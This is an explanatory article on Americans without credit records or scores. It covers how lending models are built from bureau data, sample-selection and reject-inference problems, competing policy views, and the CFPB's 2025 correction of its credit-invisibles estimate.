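# People without credit histories and the data used to train lending models

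## Credit records, credit scores and the data a lending model learns from

When someone in the United States applies for a credit card, a car loan or a mortgage, the bank usually begins by looking up their credit record, a file on their borrowing kept by a private company called a credit bureau. The three nationwide bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A statistical model converts the record into a credit score, a number that ranks the person by their risk of failing to repay. The bank uses the score, alone or with other facts, to decide whether to approve the application and on what terms. Many banks also build their own models, partly from the same records.

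These models are supervised, meaning that a developer takes many people's records from a past date, finds out which of those people later fell behind on a debt, and fits a formula that connects the records with the results. The formula therefore draws only on people whom the bureaus knew about and whose repayment somebody reported. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025), written for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of consumer lending, estimated that 2.7 percent of US adults had no credit record in December 2020 and another 9.8 percent had a record that one widely used model did not score. Together they made up about one adult in eight. How their absence affects a model depends on why they are missing, starting with how the bureaus gather information.

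### What a credit record holds

*Credit Invisibles and the Unscored* (Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara, 2016) sorts the contents of a credit record into four kinds. The most informative is the tradeline, a lender's report on a single credit account. It gives the opening date, the loan amount or credit limit, the current balance, whether the account is still open, and up to seven years of payment history. Collections are debts reported by collection agencies, and most are unpaid medical or mobile-phone bills rather than loans. Public records are legal filings, chiefly bankruptcies. The fourth kind is the inquiry, which the bureau itself adds each time a lender pulls the record because the person has applied for credit.

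Any one of these is enough to create a record. A student who applies for a store card and is refused may end up with a record that contains only one inquiry. Whether that student "has a credit record" is partly a matter of convention. The bureau holds a file, but the file shows no use of credit, and Kambara, in work for the CFPB, counted such people as having no record.

Collections and public records show only failures to pay. Someone who has never borrowed can get a bad record by, for example, leaving a hospital bill unpaid, but a good record requires at least one tradeline with enough months of payments.

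Lenders supply all this voluntarily, except for data on federal student loans, which must be reported by law. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024), a guide for economists who use bureau files, explains that shared information helps lenders avoid bad risks and gives borrowers more reason to pay, since they know a missed payment will appear on their record. The bureaus don't charge lenders to report, but a lender that does so must put its data into a set format, meet the accuracy duties of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (the main federal law on credit records), and let competitors see who its customers are and how they behave. Most large lenders report to all three bureaus. Some smaller ones report to one or two, or to none, so a borrower can have a record at Experian but not at Equifax.

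Much of what households pay each month is never reported to a credit bureau. Landlords and utilities seldom report payments, and when a rent or electricity debt does appear, a collection agency has usually reported it. A tenant may therefore pay rent on time for ten years without building a credit record, even though a neighbor's unpaid final gas bill creates one. Payday loans, car-title loans, pawnshop loans and most "buy now, pay later" purchases are also largely or wholly absent, and loans between relatives are never recorded. Bureau files also leave out income and savings. The usual credit scores ignore income because the bureaus' standard reporting formats have not included verified income.

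Credit records also don't correspond exactly to people. A bureau receives accounts from thousands of firms and has to match them to people using names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. When it can't match an account, it puts the account in a separate file, called a fragment, until it gets better information. According to Gibbs and colleagues, this happens more often to people who move frequently, who have common names, or whose accounts lack a Social Security number. These people may have a decent payment history that is stored in a fragment instead of their main file.

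Most negative items must come off a credit record after seven years, though bankruptcies can stay for ten. Accounts without serious delinquency can remain much longer, so a person who stops borrowing may keep a long, clean record that nobody has updated for years.

### Which records get a score

An adult with no record at a nationwide bureau is *credit invisible*. An adult whose record does not meet a particular model's minimum requirements is *unscored*. An unscored record is either *insufficient-unscored*, meaning it has too few accounts with long enough payment histories, or *stale-unscored*, meaning it once had enough but no lender has reported anything recently. The CFPB's researchers group the invisible and the unscored together as having *limited credit history*.

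A *thin file*, as Brevoort and colleagues use the term, is a record with two or fewer tradelines. Many thin files receive scores. For example, someone whose only account is a credit card opened two years ago and updated last month has a thin file and an ordinary score.

Who counts as unscored depends on the scoring model. myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?* lists the requirements set by FICO, the company behind the best-known scores. At least one account must have been open for six months, at least one must have been reported within the past six months, and nothing in the record may indicate that the person has died. A single account can satisfy both six-month requirements. Living people occasionally fail the last requirement because a joint account may show that the other holder has died.

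VantageScore, which the three bureaus jointly own, does not use the six-month rules. Its *Financial Inclusion* lists the people whom VantageScore 4.0 scores but conventional models do not: those with dormant files, which have had no update for six months; those with collections or public records but no credit accounts; and those whose accounts are all less than six months old. Its *Lender FAQs* attribute the wider reach to separate formulas for these people, which the company used machine learning to develop.

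FICO and VantageScore disagree about whether lenders can rely on scores based on sparse or old credit data. FICO defends its minimum data requirements by saying that three decades of analysis have shown how much data a reliable score needs and how recent that data must be. VantageScore says its scores for people who don't meet those requirements are as accurate as its scores for everyone else. The two companies compete to sell scores, so neither claim carries much weight without outside evidence.

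The disagreement shows why "unscorable", the industry's usual word, is misleading. Brevoort and colleagues point out that a developer could produce a score for anybody, even people with no record, by giving them all the same predicted risk. But the developer can't know whether the score is any good without seeing how such people repay.

### How a developer builds the model

Commercial developers keep their formulas secret. The fullest public account of building a credit-scoring model is the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Federal Reserve staff built their own model for the report, following industry practice as closely as they could. The report is old, but its procedure matches the one Gibbs and colleagues describe for today's FICO and VantageScore models.

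The staff began with a random national sample of about 300,000 TransUnion records as they stood on June 30, 2003. The *predictors*, the facts the model uses to make its forecast, came from the records as of that date. A lender deciding on an application cannot see the future, so a model developed with later information would seem more accurate in testing than it could be in use.

TransUnion had already reduced the records to 312 summary measures, such as the number of months since a person's oldest account opened. The staff divided each measure into ranges. For the age of the oldest account, the ranges might be one or two years, three to seven years, and eight or more. A computer procedure found the cut that best separated people who paid from people who did not, then made further cuts within each part until the differences were no longer statistically significant. Risk also had to either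 only rise or only fall along the scale. A short history therefore enters a model as a range on each of a few measures, with a weight that reflects how the people in that range repaid.

The staff then needed an *outcome* for the model to predict. They obtained the same people's records again as of December 31, 2004, and looked at what had happened between the two dates, a period called the *performance window*. It lasted 18 months. The industry more often uses 24 months, because a window of whole years evens out seasonal borrowing, but Congress's timetable did not allow it.

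An account was "bad" if it fell 90 or more days behind or ended in bankruptcy, repossession, collection or a write-off, and "good" if the borrower paid on time throughout. Accounts 30 or 60 days late were "indeterminate". The staff classified a person as bad if they had at least one bad account or a new collection or public record, and as good if all their accounts were good, allowing for a single payment 30 days late. They classified everyone else as indeterminate and left them out when fitting the model.

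The fitting itself finds the weights that best connect predictors with outcomes. Gibbs and colleagues describe FICO and VantageScore as logit models, which have the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that the person defaults within the window, the *x*'s are the predictors and the *b*'s are their weights. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of default. The developer then reverses and rescales this quantity, typically to a range of 300 to 850, so that a higher score means a lower risk.

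The same drop in score on that scale can add different amounts of risk, depending on where it starts. Suppose, for illustration, that every 100 points lost multiplies the odds of default by four, and that a person who scores 800 has a 0.5 percent chance of default. At 700 the chance is about 2 percent, at 600 about 7 percent, and at 500 about 24 percent. The fall from 800 to 700 adds about 1.5 percentage points of risk, compared with about 17 for the fall from 600 to 500.

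Developers commonly fit separate formulas, called scorecards, for different kinds of record. The Federal Reserve's staff used three: one for thin files, one for longer files with a serious blemish, and one for longer files without. VantageScore built its 4.0 model in the same general way, but on a much larger scale. The company took 15 million anonymous files from each of the three bureaus, with data from 2014 to 2016, and recorded who defaulted within 24 months.

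Finally, the lender sets a *cutoff*. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for examiners of credit-card banks, defines it as the score below which a bank will not extend credit. A bank chooses it by weighing the revenue from additional approvals against the losses that come with them. Some banks have staff review applications that score within a certain range. Others add further conditions, and Brevoort and colleagues mention mortgage lenders that consider only applicants with three recently updated tradelines, whatever their score. Someone with a short history can therefore have a score and still be refused a loan.

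### Ranking and calibration

Two measures of a model's quality matter for people with limited credit histories, and a model can do well on one while failing on the other.

The first is the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which measures ranking. Google's *Classification*, a tutorial for software developers, explains it as the probability that a model places a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In lending, the positive case is a default. For example, a model might give risks of 40 and 15 percent to two borrowers who later default, and 20, 10 and 5 percent to three who repay. Of the six possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the model ranks the defaulter as riskier in all but one, the pair with the 15 percent defaulter and the 20 percent repayer. The AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking would give 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

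*Calibration* is how closely the predicted risk matches the actual rate of default. If a model assigns each of 100 people a 10 percent chance of default and ten of them default, the forecast was right for the group as a whole. But if half of them have long credit histories and half have short ones, and two of the defaults came from the long-history half and eight from the short-history half, the actual rates were 4 percent and 16 percent, and the forecast was wrong for both halves. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University on fairness in prediction therefore define calibration group by group, so that people with the same score should have the same actual probability of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. VantageScore runs this kind of test when it checks its models for statistical bias, comparing the default rates of people with similar scores.

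AUC does not measure calibration. If a calibrated model's predicted risk were halved for every borrower, each prediction would be half what it should be, but the AUC would stay the same because the borrowers' order would not change. Conversely, if every credit-invisible adult received the same score, equal to the group's true average risk, the score would be calibrated for the group, but its AUC within the group would be 0.5 because it does not rank its members. A lender using only that score would have to accept or refuse them all.

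### Three points at which people drop out

The FDIC's chapter tells examiners that the sample used to develop a model must resemble the population the bank will apply it to. The sample often cannot meet this requirement for people with little or no credit history, as three hypothetical examples show.

Kayla is 19. She pays her share of the rent to a roommate, has a prepaid phone, and uses a debit card. Tomasz moved to the US from Poland ten months ago and got his first US credit card four months ago. The mortgage and two cards he had in Poland don't appear in an American credit record. Ruth is 76. She paid off her house long ago, closed her last credit card three years ago, and has never missed a payment. A developer now copies the records as they stand on a given date and waits two years.

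Kayla has no record on the starting date, so she is not in the sample. No rule excluded her, and the developer, working from a bureau's files, cannot tell that she is missing. If she had applied for a store card the month before and been refused, she would have a file containing one inquiry. That file would not meet FICO's minimum rules or fit any of the three groups that VantageScore adds. Suppose instead that she opens her first card a month after the starting date. Two years later the bureau has a record of how she repaid, but the developer has no data about her from the starting date to explain it.

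Tomasz has a credit record, but the developer's own rules may remove it from the data. His card is two months too new to meet FICO's requirements. The Federal Reserve's staff applied a similar rule. They kept only records that two existing commercial models had scored at the start, and most of the records they excluded had no credit accounts, or only very new or inactive ones. One model's minimum requirements can therefore carry over into the data for the next. Yet Tomasz's card is open, and in two years the bureau will know whether he paid it. A developer willing to include new files, as VantageScore is, could learn from his file.

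Looser rules would not do the same for Ruth. Her record is long and spotless, and a model that accepts dormant files will give her a score, but she lacks *observed performance*, an account on which the outcome can appear. In Brevoort and colleagues' version of the test, an account counted if it was open and in good standing at the start of the window or if it opened within the first three months. Ruth has no such account and doesn't want one. If she took out a car loan in the tenth month, it would not count. Such accounts are uncommon among people with unscored records, and the developer can fit a formula for dormant files only on people who had one. The developer will then apply that formula to Ruth and everyone like her.

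| | Record on the starting date | Score under FICO's minimum rules | Score from VantageScore 4.0 | Outcome two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayla, 19 | None | No | No | None, unless she opens an account early in the window |
| Tomasz, recent immigrant | One card, four months old | No | Yes | Observed |
| Ruth, 76 | Long and clean, no update for three years | No | Yes | None |

A lender that builds a model from its own applicants also lacks repayment data for those it rejected, a condition that statisticians call *selective labels*. According to the FDIC's chapter, developers commonly fill the gap by assuming how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice known as *reject inference*, because lending to them to find out would cost too much.

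The usual check on a finished model does not reveal any of this. Developers often set aside part of the development sample, score it with the new model and check whether the model still ranks people well. Kayla is missing from that part for the same reason she is missing from the rest. Ruth may be in the bureau's files and may even have a score, but there is no outcome to compare it with, so she is not counted in the AUC or the measure of calibration. A model can therefore do well on both measures and still be wrong about her.

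## Four views of what the missing histories mean

All sides agree that people like Kayla, Tomasz and Ruth are largely absent from the data used to train lending models, but they disagree about what follows from that. Companies that sell credit scores, some lenders, and researchers on financial inclusion say that lenders turn away many good borrowers for lack of information. Statisticians reply that nobody knows whether the people turned away would have repaid. A team of economists working with Census data has found that unpaid bills explain far more of the inequality in American credit than missing records do. Advocates for poor households warn that a fuller record can leave a person worse off.

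### Lenders turn away people they know too little about

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center that tests new data and methods for lending, has set out this view in detail. Cochran, in *The Next Frontier*, a 2021 essay for a Federal Reserve journal, argues that lenders may refuse applicants because assessing them is difficult, even when they don't pose too much risk. A bank could fill the gaps in a credit record by asking for pay slips and account statements, but checking them takes staff time, and the investors who buy loans prefer information they can easily compare across many borrowers, so refusing the applicant is often cheaper.

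Cochran extends the argument to people who have scores. Suppose a lender can afford a default rate of 5 percent, and 12 of every 100 applicants in some score range would default. The lender refuses all 100, including the 88 who would have repaid. Now suppose the lender can also see their bank accounts, and 60 of the applicants keep a steady balance. If only two of those 60 would default, the lender can approve all 60 at a default rate of about 3 percent. The other ten defaulters are among the 40 without a steady balance, whom the lender still refuses.

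In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a FinRegLab study supported by JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, Zhao and Cochran (2025) propose two remedies, bank-account data and machine learning. Bank-account data show recent income, reserves and spending, and customers can allow lenders to see them electronically. Machine-learning models are more flexible than conventional ones and may find patterns that hold only within small groups of borrowers, which a conventional model with a handful of scorecards can miss. For people with no bureau record, Zhao and Cochran suggest models that use bank data alone.

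Their data can't show how well this would work for Kayla. The dataset matched bank accounts to credit records through a loan that appeared in both, so everyone in it had borrowed. Zhao and Cochran also dropped the few people who had no credit score, because they wanted to compare their models with a commercial score. They believe bank data would have looked more useful with more such people in the sample, but acknowledge that they can't be sure.

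Score developers make the bolder claim that millions of creditworthy people are being overlooked. VantageScore (2026) published a study by OGMA Risk & Analytics, whose Matt Komos describes these people as "hiding in plain sight". Most of the additional people VantageScore 4.0 can score have dormant files like Ruth's, and a large majority of that group score in the middle range or better. VantageScore repeats that its scores for these people are as reliable as its other scores, but it can check this only for people who had an account to default on, and Ruth has no such account.

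In *Getting More Americans Into Homes Is the Goal*, a reply to VantageScore, FICO shares the goal of wider lending but argues that these people lack "credit readiness", which another score would not supply. According to FICO, people with dormant files have mostly chosen to stop borrowing and seldom apply for credit, people who have only collections on file get low scores from every model, and newcomers to credit qualify for a FICO score within months (Tomasz needs to wait only two). FICO adds that hardly any recent mortgages went to people without one of its older scores. But that number would be small regardless of readiness if lenders use those scores to decide who gets a mortgage. A low rate of applications is also ambiguous, because people who expect a refusal may not apply.

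### Nobody has seen how they would repay

In the example of the 60 applicants with steady bank balances, the number of future defaulters was given. A real developer has to learn it from whether past borrowers with steady balances repaid their loans. Brevoort and colleagues object to much of the enthusiasm for new data for this reason. Bank, rent and utility records give a model more predictors but not more outcomes, because a person can default on a loan only after getting one.

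Brevoort and colleagues allow an exception when the developer changes what the model predicts. For example, a developer could train a model to forecast missed rent, since many people without credit records pay rent. A lender using that model would have to assume that people pay card bills about as reliably as they pay rent.

Data on borrowers may be a poor guide to similar people who never borrowed, according to Brevoort and colleagues. The borrowers found a willing lender, perhaps because of something the credit record doesn't show, such as a parent with good credit who applied jointly. People who sought a loan and failed to get one may have been weaker in those respects. Once a lender adopts the new model, it starts approving some of them, and more may default than the model predicted. Lenders that expect this protect themselves with extra conditions, like the three-tradeline rule of some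 mortgage lenders, so a person may gain a score without gaining access to a loan.

Statisticians had found the same difficulty in lenders' own application files. Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*, sort the methods of reject inference into three classes: extending a model built on accepted applicants to the rest, using the characteristics of refused applicants, and bringing in information from elsewhere. They conclude that the characteristics of refused applicants cannot help without further assumptions. Henley (1995), in *Statistical aspects of credit scoring*, a doctoral thesis that Hand supervised, complains that much earlier work rested on a poor understanding of this limit.

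Suppose 100 people with identical application forms ask a bank for a loan. The bank approves 70, of whom seven default, and refuses 30. If it had approved everyone, between seven and 37 people would have defaulted, depending on how many of the 30 repaid. The bank can't narrow that range using the 30 forms, because they contain nothing about repayment.

A developer can fill the gap by assuming that the bank chose among the 100 for reasons unrelated to whether they would repay. The 30 would then default at about the same 10 percent rate as the 70. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a paper on training credit models, states this assumption more generally: among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who would repay and those who would default are equally likely to get a loan. Staff decisions can make the assumption false. For example, the paper mentions British applicants whom staff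 may refuse because of a court judgment for debt, even though the scoring model would accept them. If the developer's data omit the judgment, the refused applicants will look safer than they are.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) restates this view. It returns to a German bank's loan applications, which its author and others had analyzed more than a decade earlier with reject inference, a statistical correction for the missing outcomes. The author now finds that the bank's records cannot show how large that correction should be.

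On this view, more data on loan outcomes would help. A lender can get it by approving some applicants whom its model would refuse and recording whether they repay. Researchers can sometimes find it elsewhere. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) assessed how risky rejected mortgage applicants were by looking at whether they defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. This method works only for people who have another loan, so it wouldn't work for Kayla.

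Brevoort and colleagues also want more evidence from anyone who promotes a new kind of data. Researchers who show that adding utility payments makes a model more accurate, for example, should also find out how many people without credit histories have utility accounts in their own names, and should test the model on a sample that represents people without histories. Kayla, who pays her share of the rent to a roommate, might appear in neither rent nor utility data.

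### Unpaid bills matter more than missing records

In June 2025 the CFPB roughly halved its earlier estimate of the number of people without credit records. According to American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*, Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, asked whether it was time to rethink the whole approach to credit invisibility. Jennifer Tescher of the Financial Health Network, a nonprofit, concluded instead that people who have a file but no score now deserve more of the attention.

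In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) question how much missing records contribute to unequal access to credit. They linked a credit bureau's files to Census and tax records for more than 25 million people. By age 30, Black Americans and the children of poor parents are about as likely as others to have a credit record, and young adults of different backgrounds have opened similar numbers of accounts. If missing records were keeping these groups out of the credit market, they should have noticeably fewer records than others.

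Their credit scores are far apart, however, and already were at 25. Bakker and colleagues found that delinquencies, meaning here debts at least 90 days overdue, account for most of the difference between high and low scores at that age. The most common source is an unpaid phone, television, electricity or gas bill that has gone to a debt collector. Missed payments on loans and credit cards are much less common.

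Bakker and colleagues find that the scores understate, rather than exaggerate, the risk of lending to disadvantaged groups. Among people with the same score, Black borrowers and those from low-income families later fall behind on payments more often than white borrowers and those from high-income families.

Another reply is that some groups have less money. This explains some of the gaps in delinquency, since people with higher incomes pay more reliably, but differences in income and wealth together account for only a minority of them. A larger part seems to begin in childhood. Bakker and colleagues compared people whose families had moved between counties when they were children of different ages. The longer a child had lived in a place where people tend to pay on time, the less likely that child was to fall behind on payments as an adult, even without a higher income. They attribute at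 least half of the differences between hometowns to this effect.

The evidence is strongest for hometowns. Bakker and colleagues call its extension to race and class suggestive, along with their explanation that children absorb local habits and attitudes about money. They note that the failure of financial institutions, including the Freedman's Savings Bank, which served formerly enslaved people after the Civil War, may have shaped families' behavior for generations, and they do not treat these habits as a matter of character.

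They also state that their results do not rule out discrimination in lending, and they cite a large literature that documents racial gaps, especially where loan officers have discretion. Even if a score were accurate, a loan officer could still treat two people with the same score differently.

The findings of Bakker and colleagues, who don't propose a new way of scoring, suggest acting before the first unpaid bill goes to a collector, and even earlier, in the places where children grow up. Money alone may not be enough. In a trial they cite, cash payments of $1,000 a month for three years did not significantly change delinquency.

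These findings concern gaps between groups and don't show how lenders treat people who have no credit record. About one in eleven people in the Census data still had no record at 30. The study also uses VantageScore 4.0, which scores many files that FICO's rules exclude, so groups with similar shares of people who have a record could differ more in the share who have a FICO score.

### A fuller record can leave people worse off

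Supporters of "full-file" reporting want electricity and gas companies to report every monthly payment, not only debts sent to collectors, so that people who pay on time can build a credit history. For more than fifteen years, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a nonprofit that works on behalf of low-income people, has opposed making this compulsory.

Howat (2009) made the center's original case in *Full Utility Credit Reporting*. Many poor households don't have enough income to cover necessities, so some bill will be late however carefully they budget. At present, most of those late payments never reach a credit record. In Massachusetts in June 2009, about a third of gas customers on the low-income rate were 60 or more days behind, while fewer than one in a hundred had had a debt written off. Full reporting would add the late payments of customers who were behind to their credit records,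 along with everyone's on-time payments.

NCLC's current statement, *Full File Utility Credit Reporting* (2026), warns that a person could "trade no score for a low score". Landlords, employers and insurers also look at credit reports, and the center says that a bad history does more damage with them than no history. A low score also attracts companies that sell expensive credit, such as cards with high fees. On this view, a person like Kayla is better off with no credit history than with one that shows a winter of late gas bills.

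Many states forbid utilities to cut off elderly or seriously ill customers, or anyone in hardship during the coldest months. A family that relies on such a rule and catches up in spring would be marked late repeatedly for using a protection the state intended it to use. Howat adds that states define lateness differently. When he wrote, a bill in Alabama was due after 10 days, while electricity customers in Georgia had 45. The same payment habits could therefore produce different records in different states, which would also make the data harder to use in a model.

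Howat suspects a second motive behind full reporting, which is to get customers to pay their utility bills first. In a 2009 study, the Political and Economic Research Council (PERC), a research group that promotes full reporting, asked how to get customers to do this. Howat responds that they would then give something else lower priority. In a survey of households receiving help with energy costs, about a third had gone without food for at least a day.

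In its reply, *NCLC Supports the “3 Ps” of Lending* (2013), PERC accuses the center of dwelling on hypothetical harm to a small share of people while ignoring the harm of leaving payments unreported. The three Ps are pawn shops, predatory lenders and payday lenders, which PERC thinks the center supports in effect by defending the status quo. Each side believes the other's policy sends poor people to expensive lenders.

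The center's remedy is consent. In a coalition letter it led, the center opposed a bill on full-file reporting but did not object to customers choosing to have their utility payments reported, or to rent data if landlords report them appropriately (NCLC, 2016). *Credit Scoring and the Risk of Inclusion*, from the research institute Data & Society, raises the broader worry that such inclusion might amount to "compulsory visibility", in which people must accept surveillance, and whatever penalties come with it, to take part in the credit system at all.

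### What can be true together

The case for more data and the doubt about missing outcomes are compatible, because the first is about how people would behave and the second is about what anyone can know from existing records. Ruth would very likely repay a car loan, even though no one could confirm that from a credit file. The two views conflict only when someone offers good results among borrowers as proof of how people who never borrowed would behave.

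Blattner and Nelson accept part of each view. They find that scores predict default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, mainly because those applicants' records contain less useful information. Fitting a separate model for each group, or switching to machine learning, did little to close the gap. Their work supports FinRegLab's call for new data but casts doubt on its hope that better modeling can help on its own, at least if the aim is equally accurate scores for everyone.

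Cochran is partly addressing a different question from Bakker's team. Many individuals without a record may deserve a loan even if missing records explain little of the gap between groups. Cochran also grants that disparities in income and wealth make it unsurprising that Black and Hispanic households fall behind on payments more often. NCLC's *No Silver Bullet* likewise traces racial gaps in credit scores to causes outside the credit file, including housing segregation and employment discrimination.

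Both sides of the argument over full reporting can cite Bakker and colleagues' finding about phone and utility bills. It suggests that many young people struggle with the bills that utilities would report. But a young person who misses one of these bills and pays fifty others usually has only the missed one on record now.

The disagreement about income is sharper. Howat blames late payment on household budgets that are too small to cover the bills, whereas Bakker and colleagues find that income explains only a small part of the gaps between groups. Both could be right, because income may well determine whether a particular poor family pays its gas bill in February, even if it does not explain why two groups with similar incomes pay at different rates.

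The remedies can also conflict with each other. If a lender approves risky applicants to learn from them, some will default, and the defaults will go on their records. Asking for consent avoids much of the harm the NCLC fears, but people with good payment histories have more reason to agree, so a model trained on volunteers may be wrong about everyone else.

| Question of fact | Those who say yes | Those who say no or doubt it |
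|---|---|---|
| Does the lack of a score keep many people who want a loan, and could repay it, from getting one? | Cochran; VantageScore | FICO |
| Can borrowers' repayment show how similar people without loans would repay? | VantageScore, in applying its scores to both | Brevoort and colleagues; Hand and Henley, unless further assumptions hold |
| Do missing records explain much of the gap in credit access between racial and income groups? | Cochran, in part | Bakker and colleagues |
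| Does low income explain most of the difference between groups in late payment? | Howat | Bakker and colleagues |
| Would compulsory utility reporting hurt more poor households than it helps? | NCLC | PERC |

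## How many adults have no credit record or no score

How much these disagreements matter depends partly on how many people they concern. That number is hard to establish because nobody keeps a list of people without credit records. Credit bureaus can't count people they have no records on, and the big government surveys that include these people have no questions that would identify them. Before 2015, estimates varied widely and were seldom published with a method. The CFPB published the first documented count that year and corrected it in 2025.

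### Counting by subtraction

*Data Point* (Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara, 2015) calculates the number of credit invisible adults, those with no credit record, by subtracting the number of adults who had a record from the number of adults in the 2010 Census.

The count of credit records came from a sample that the CFPB had bought from one of the three bureaus. It contained one in every 48 of the bureau's records as of December 2010, with the names removed. The sample had about 4.91 million records, and multiplying by 48 gives an estimate of 236 million in total. The Census had counted only 235 million adults, so these figures would imply that nobody was credit invisible.

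Removing the records of people who had died left about 227 million, which was 7 to 8 million fewer than the number of adults. Fragments were a harder problem. These are separate files that a bureau creates for accounts it can't match to anyone. A person with a main record and two fragments counts as three people, so the estimate of adults without a record comes out two too low.

A fragment looks much like the record of someone who has just started to borrow. To tell them apart, Brevoort and colleagues looked for the same records in the bureau's files four years later, in December 2014, and discarded any that had disappeared. The bureau had merged more than half of the discarded records into older ones, which is direct evidence that they were fragments. The rest had disappeared without a recorded merger.

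A record can also disappear because its contents have become too old to report. Brevoort and colleagues doubted that this explained many cases, since most of the records that disappeared had received new information shortly before December 2010. They thought it more likely that a lender had reported an account with errors and later reported it again under the right person.

They also discarded records that had no year of birth in either 2010 or 2014, because bureaus rely on birth dates to match accounts to people. Most of these records contained the accounts of authorized users, people who may use someone else's credit card but don't owe the debt. Lenders often collect few details about these users.

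| Records discarded as likely fragments | Number in the sample | Addition to the estimate of invisible adults |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into another record by 2014 | 138,152 | 6.6 million |
| Gone by 2014, with no recorded merger | 104,575 | 5.0 million |
| No year of birth in 2010 or 2014 | 153,152 | 7.4 million |

The rules for discarding records account for about 19 million of the 26 million adults whom the CFPB reported as credit invisible, so the estimate depended heavily on the researchers' judgment.

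Mistakes in that judgment can make the counts too high or too low. Suppose an 18-year-old's only account is a parent's credit card, and the card company never asked for a birth date. The rules discard the record, and the 18-year-old is counted as "invisible". Discarding too many records overstates the number of invisible adults and understates the number of unscored adults, since many of the discarded records had no score. Keeping too many fragments has the opposite effects.

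Brevoort and colleagues expected their estimate of adults with no credit record to be slightly too low, because they thought they had probably counted too many records. They suspected that many records containing only a debt in collection, or only a public record, were fragments, but they kept them all because they believed that even more were somebody's main record. Dropping them all would have raised the estimate by 2.5 million.

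According to the final estimates for December 2010, 26 million adults (11.0 percent) were credit invisible, meaning they had no credit record, and another 19.4 million (8.3 percent) had a record but no score. The unscored were split almost evenly between people with too little credit history and people with no recent history. The remaining 188.6 million adults had a score.

### The 2025 correction

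The figure of 26 million was almost twice as high as it should have been. The CFPB corrected it on June 23, 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB issues correction of “credit invisibles” estimate* (2025). Kambara explains that the sample had lacked records containing only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts, a problem unrelated to the fragment rules. Because the CFPB subtracted its estimate of people with records from the Census count, it wrongly counted the people missing from its sample as credit invisible.

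In 2010, a person with a long, clean credit record whose accounts were all closed would have been counted as having no record. American Banker reported that the credit bureau had left such files out of the data it supplied. David Silberman, a former CFPB official, told the newspaper that the omission was material to the estimate.

The 2015 count also had a smaller error in the other direction, because it included files containing only inquiries as credit records. Kambara moved the people with these files into the group without a record.

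Kambara made the correction in two steps. Moving the inquiry-only files to the invisible group in the old sample raised the invisible share from 11.0 to 12.0 percent and lowered the share with too little history to score by about the same amount. Kambara then switched to a new sample, which contains 2 percent of one bureau's records and includes the kinds of files the old one lacked. The invisible share fell to 5.8 percent, or 13.5 million people.

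| Percentage of US adults | No record | Insufficient history | Stale history | All unscored | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, as published in 2015 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 80.7 |
| 2010, old sample, inquiry-only files moved | 12.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 80.7 |
| 2010, corrected | 5.8 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 12.7 | 81.6 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

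The correction lowered the share of adults without a score from 19.3 percent to 18.4 percent, but the figures in its summary add up to about 18.4 percent both before and after. The summary measures the fall in the invisible share, to 5.8 percent, from the 11.0 percent published in 2015. It measures the rise in the unscored share, to 12.7 percent, from the intermediate step's 7.4 percent instead of the published 8.3 percent.

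Mixing estimates has already caused at least one error. *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025), from AFSA, a trade association of consumer lenders, gives the earlier estimate of unscored adults as 8.3 percent, or 17.2 million people. But 8.3 percent corresponds to 19.4 million people, and the 17.2 million figure corresponds to 7.4 percent.

Kambara lists collection-only records among those missing from the old sample. But that sample must have contained some of them, because the 2015 study calculated that including such records had lowered its count of credit-invisible adults by 2.1 million. Perhaps the bureau supplied some and omitted others, but the correction doesn't address this.

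### Most people without a score have a record

The correction barely changed the estimated number of adults without a score in 2010, but it reduced the share of them who had no credit record from well over half (26 million of 45 million) to just under a third (13.5 million of about 43 million).

By December 2020, the share was smaller still. Kambara estimates that about 32 million of 258 million adults had no score. Of these, 7.0 million had no record, like Kayla, and 25.4 million had a record that couldn't be scored. About 15 million people had stale records, like Ruth, and about 10 million had too little history, like Tomasz.

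The corrected figures mean that most people without a conventional credit score do have a credit bureau record that someone building a lending model could find. But an unscored record may contain very little that helps predict repayment. The records missing from the old sample were mainly those with only collections or closed accounts, and a lender can't tell from a single unpaid phone bill whether the person has ever repaid a loan.

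The number of adults without a credit record fell from 13.5 million in 2010 to 7.0 million in 2020, measured the same way at both dates, while the adult population grew by more than 20 million. Comparing the original 2010 estimate of 26 million with the 2020 figure gives a decline of 19 million, but about 12 million of that difference comes from the correction to the 2010 estimate.

Over the same decade, the share of adults with a score rose from 81.6 to 87.5 percent. Kambara notes that this is consistent with the share of households without a bank account falling from 8.2 percent in 2011 to 5.4 percent in 2019, since such households are much less likely to have a credit card or personal loan. The comparison makes the rise in scored adults more believable but doesn't show what caused it.

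### Why linked Census data give a higher figure

Estimating the number of credit-invisible adults by subtraction becomes less reliable as that number shrinks. In 2020, the CFPB subtracted about 251 million people with records from 258 million adults, which left about 7 million. If the count of records were off by 1 percent, or about 2.5 million, the number of invisible adults could be anywhere from 4.5 million to 9.5 million. A similar error would have mattered much less to the original estimate of 26 million.

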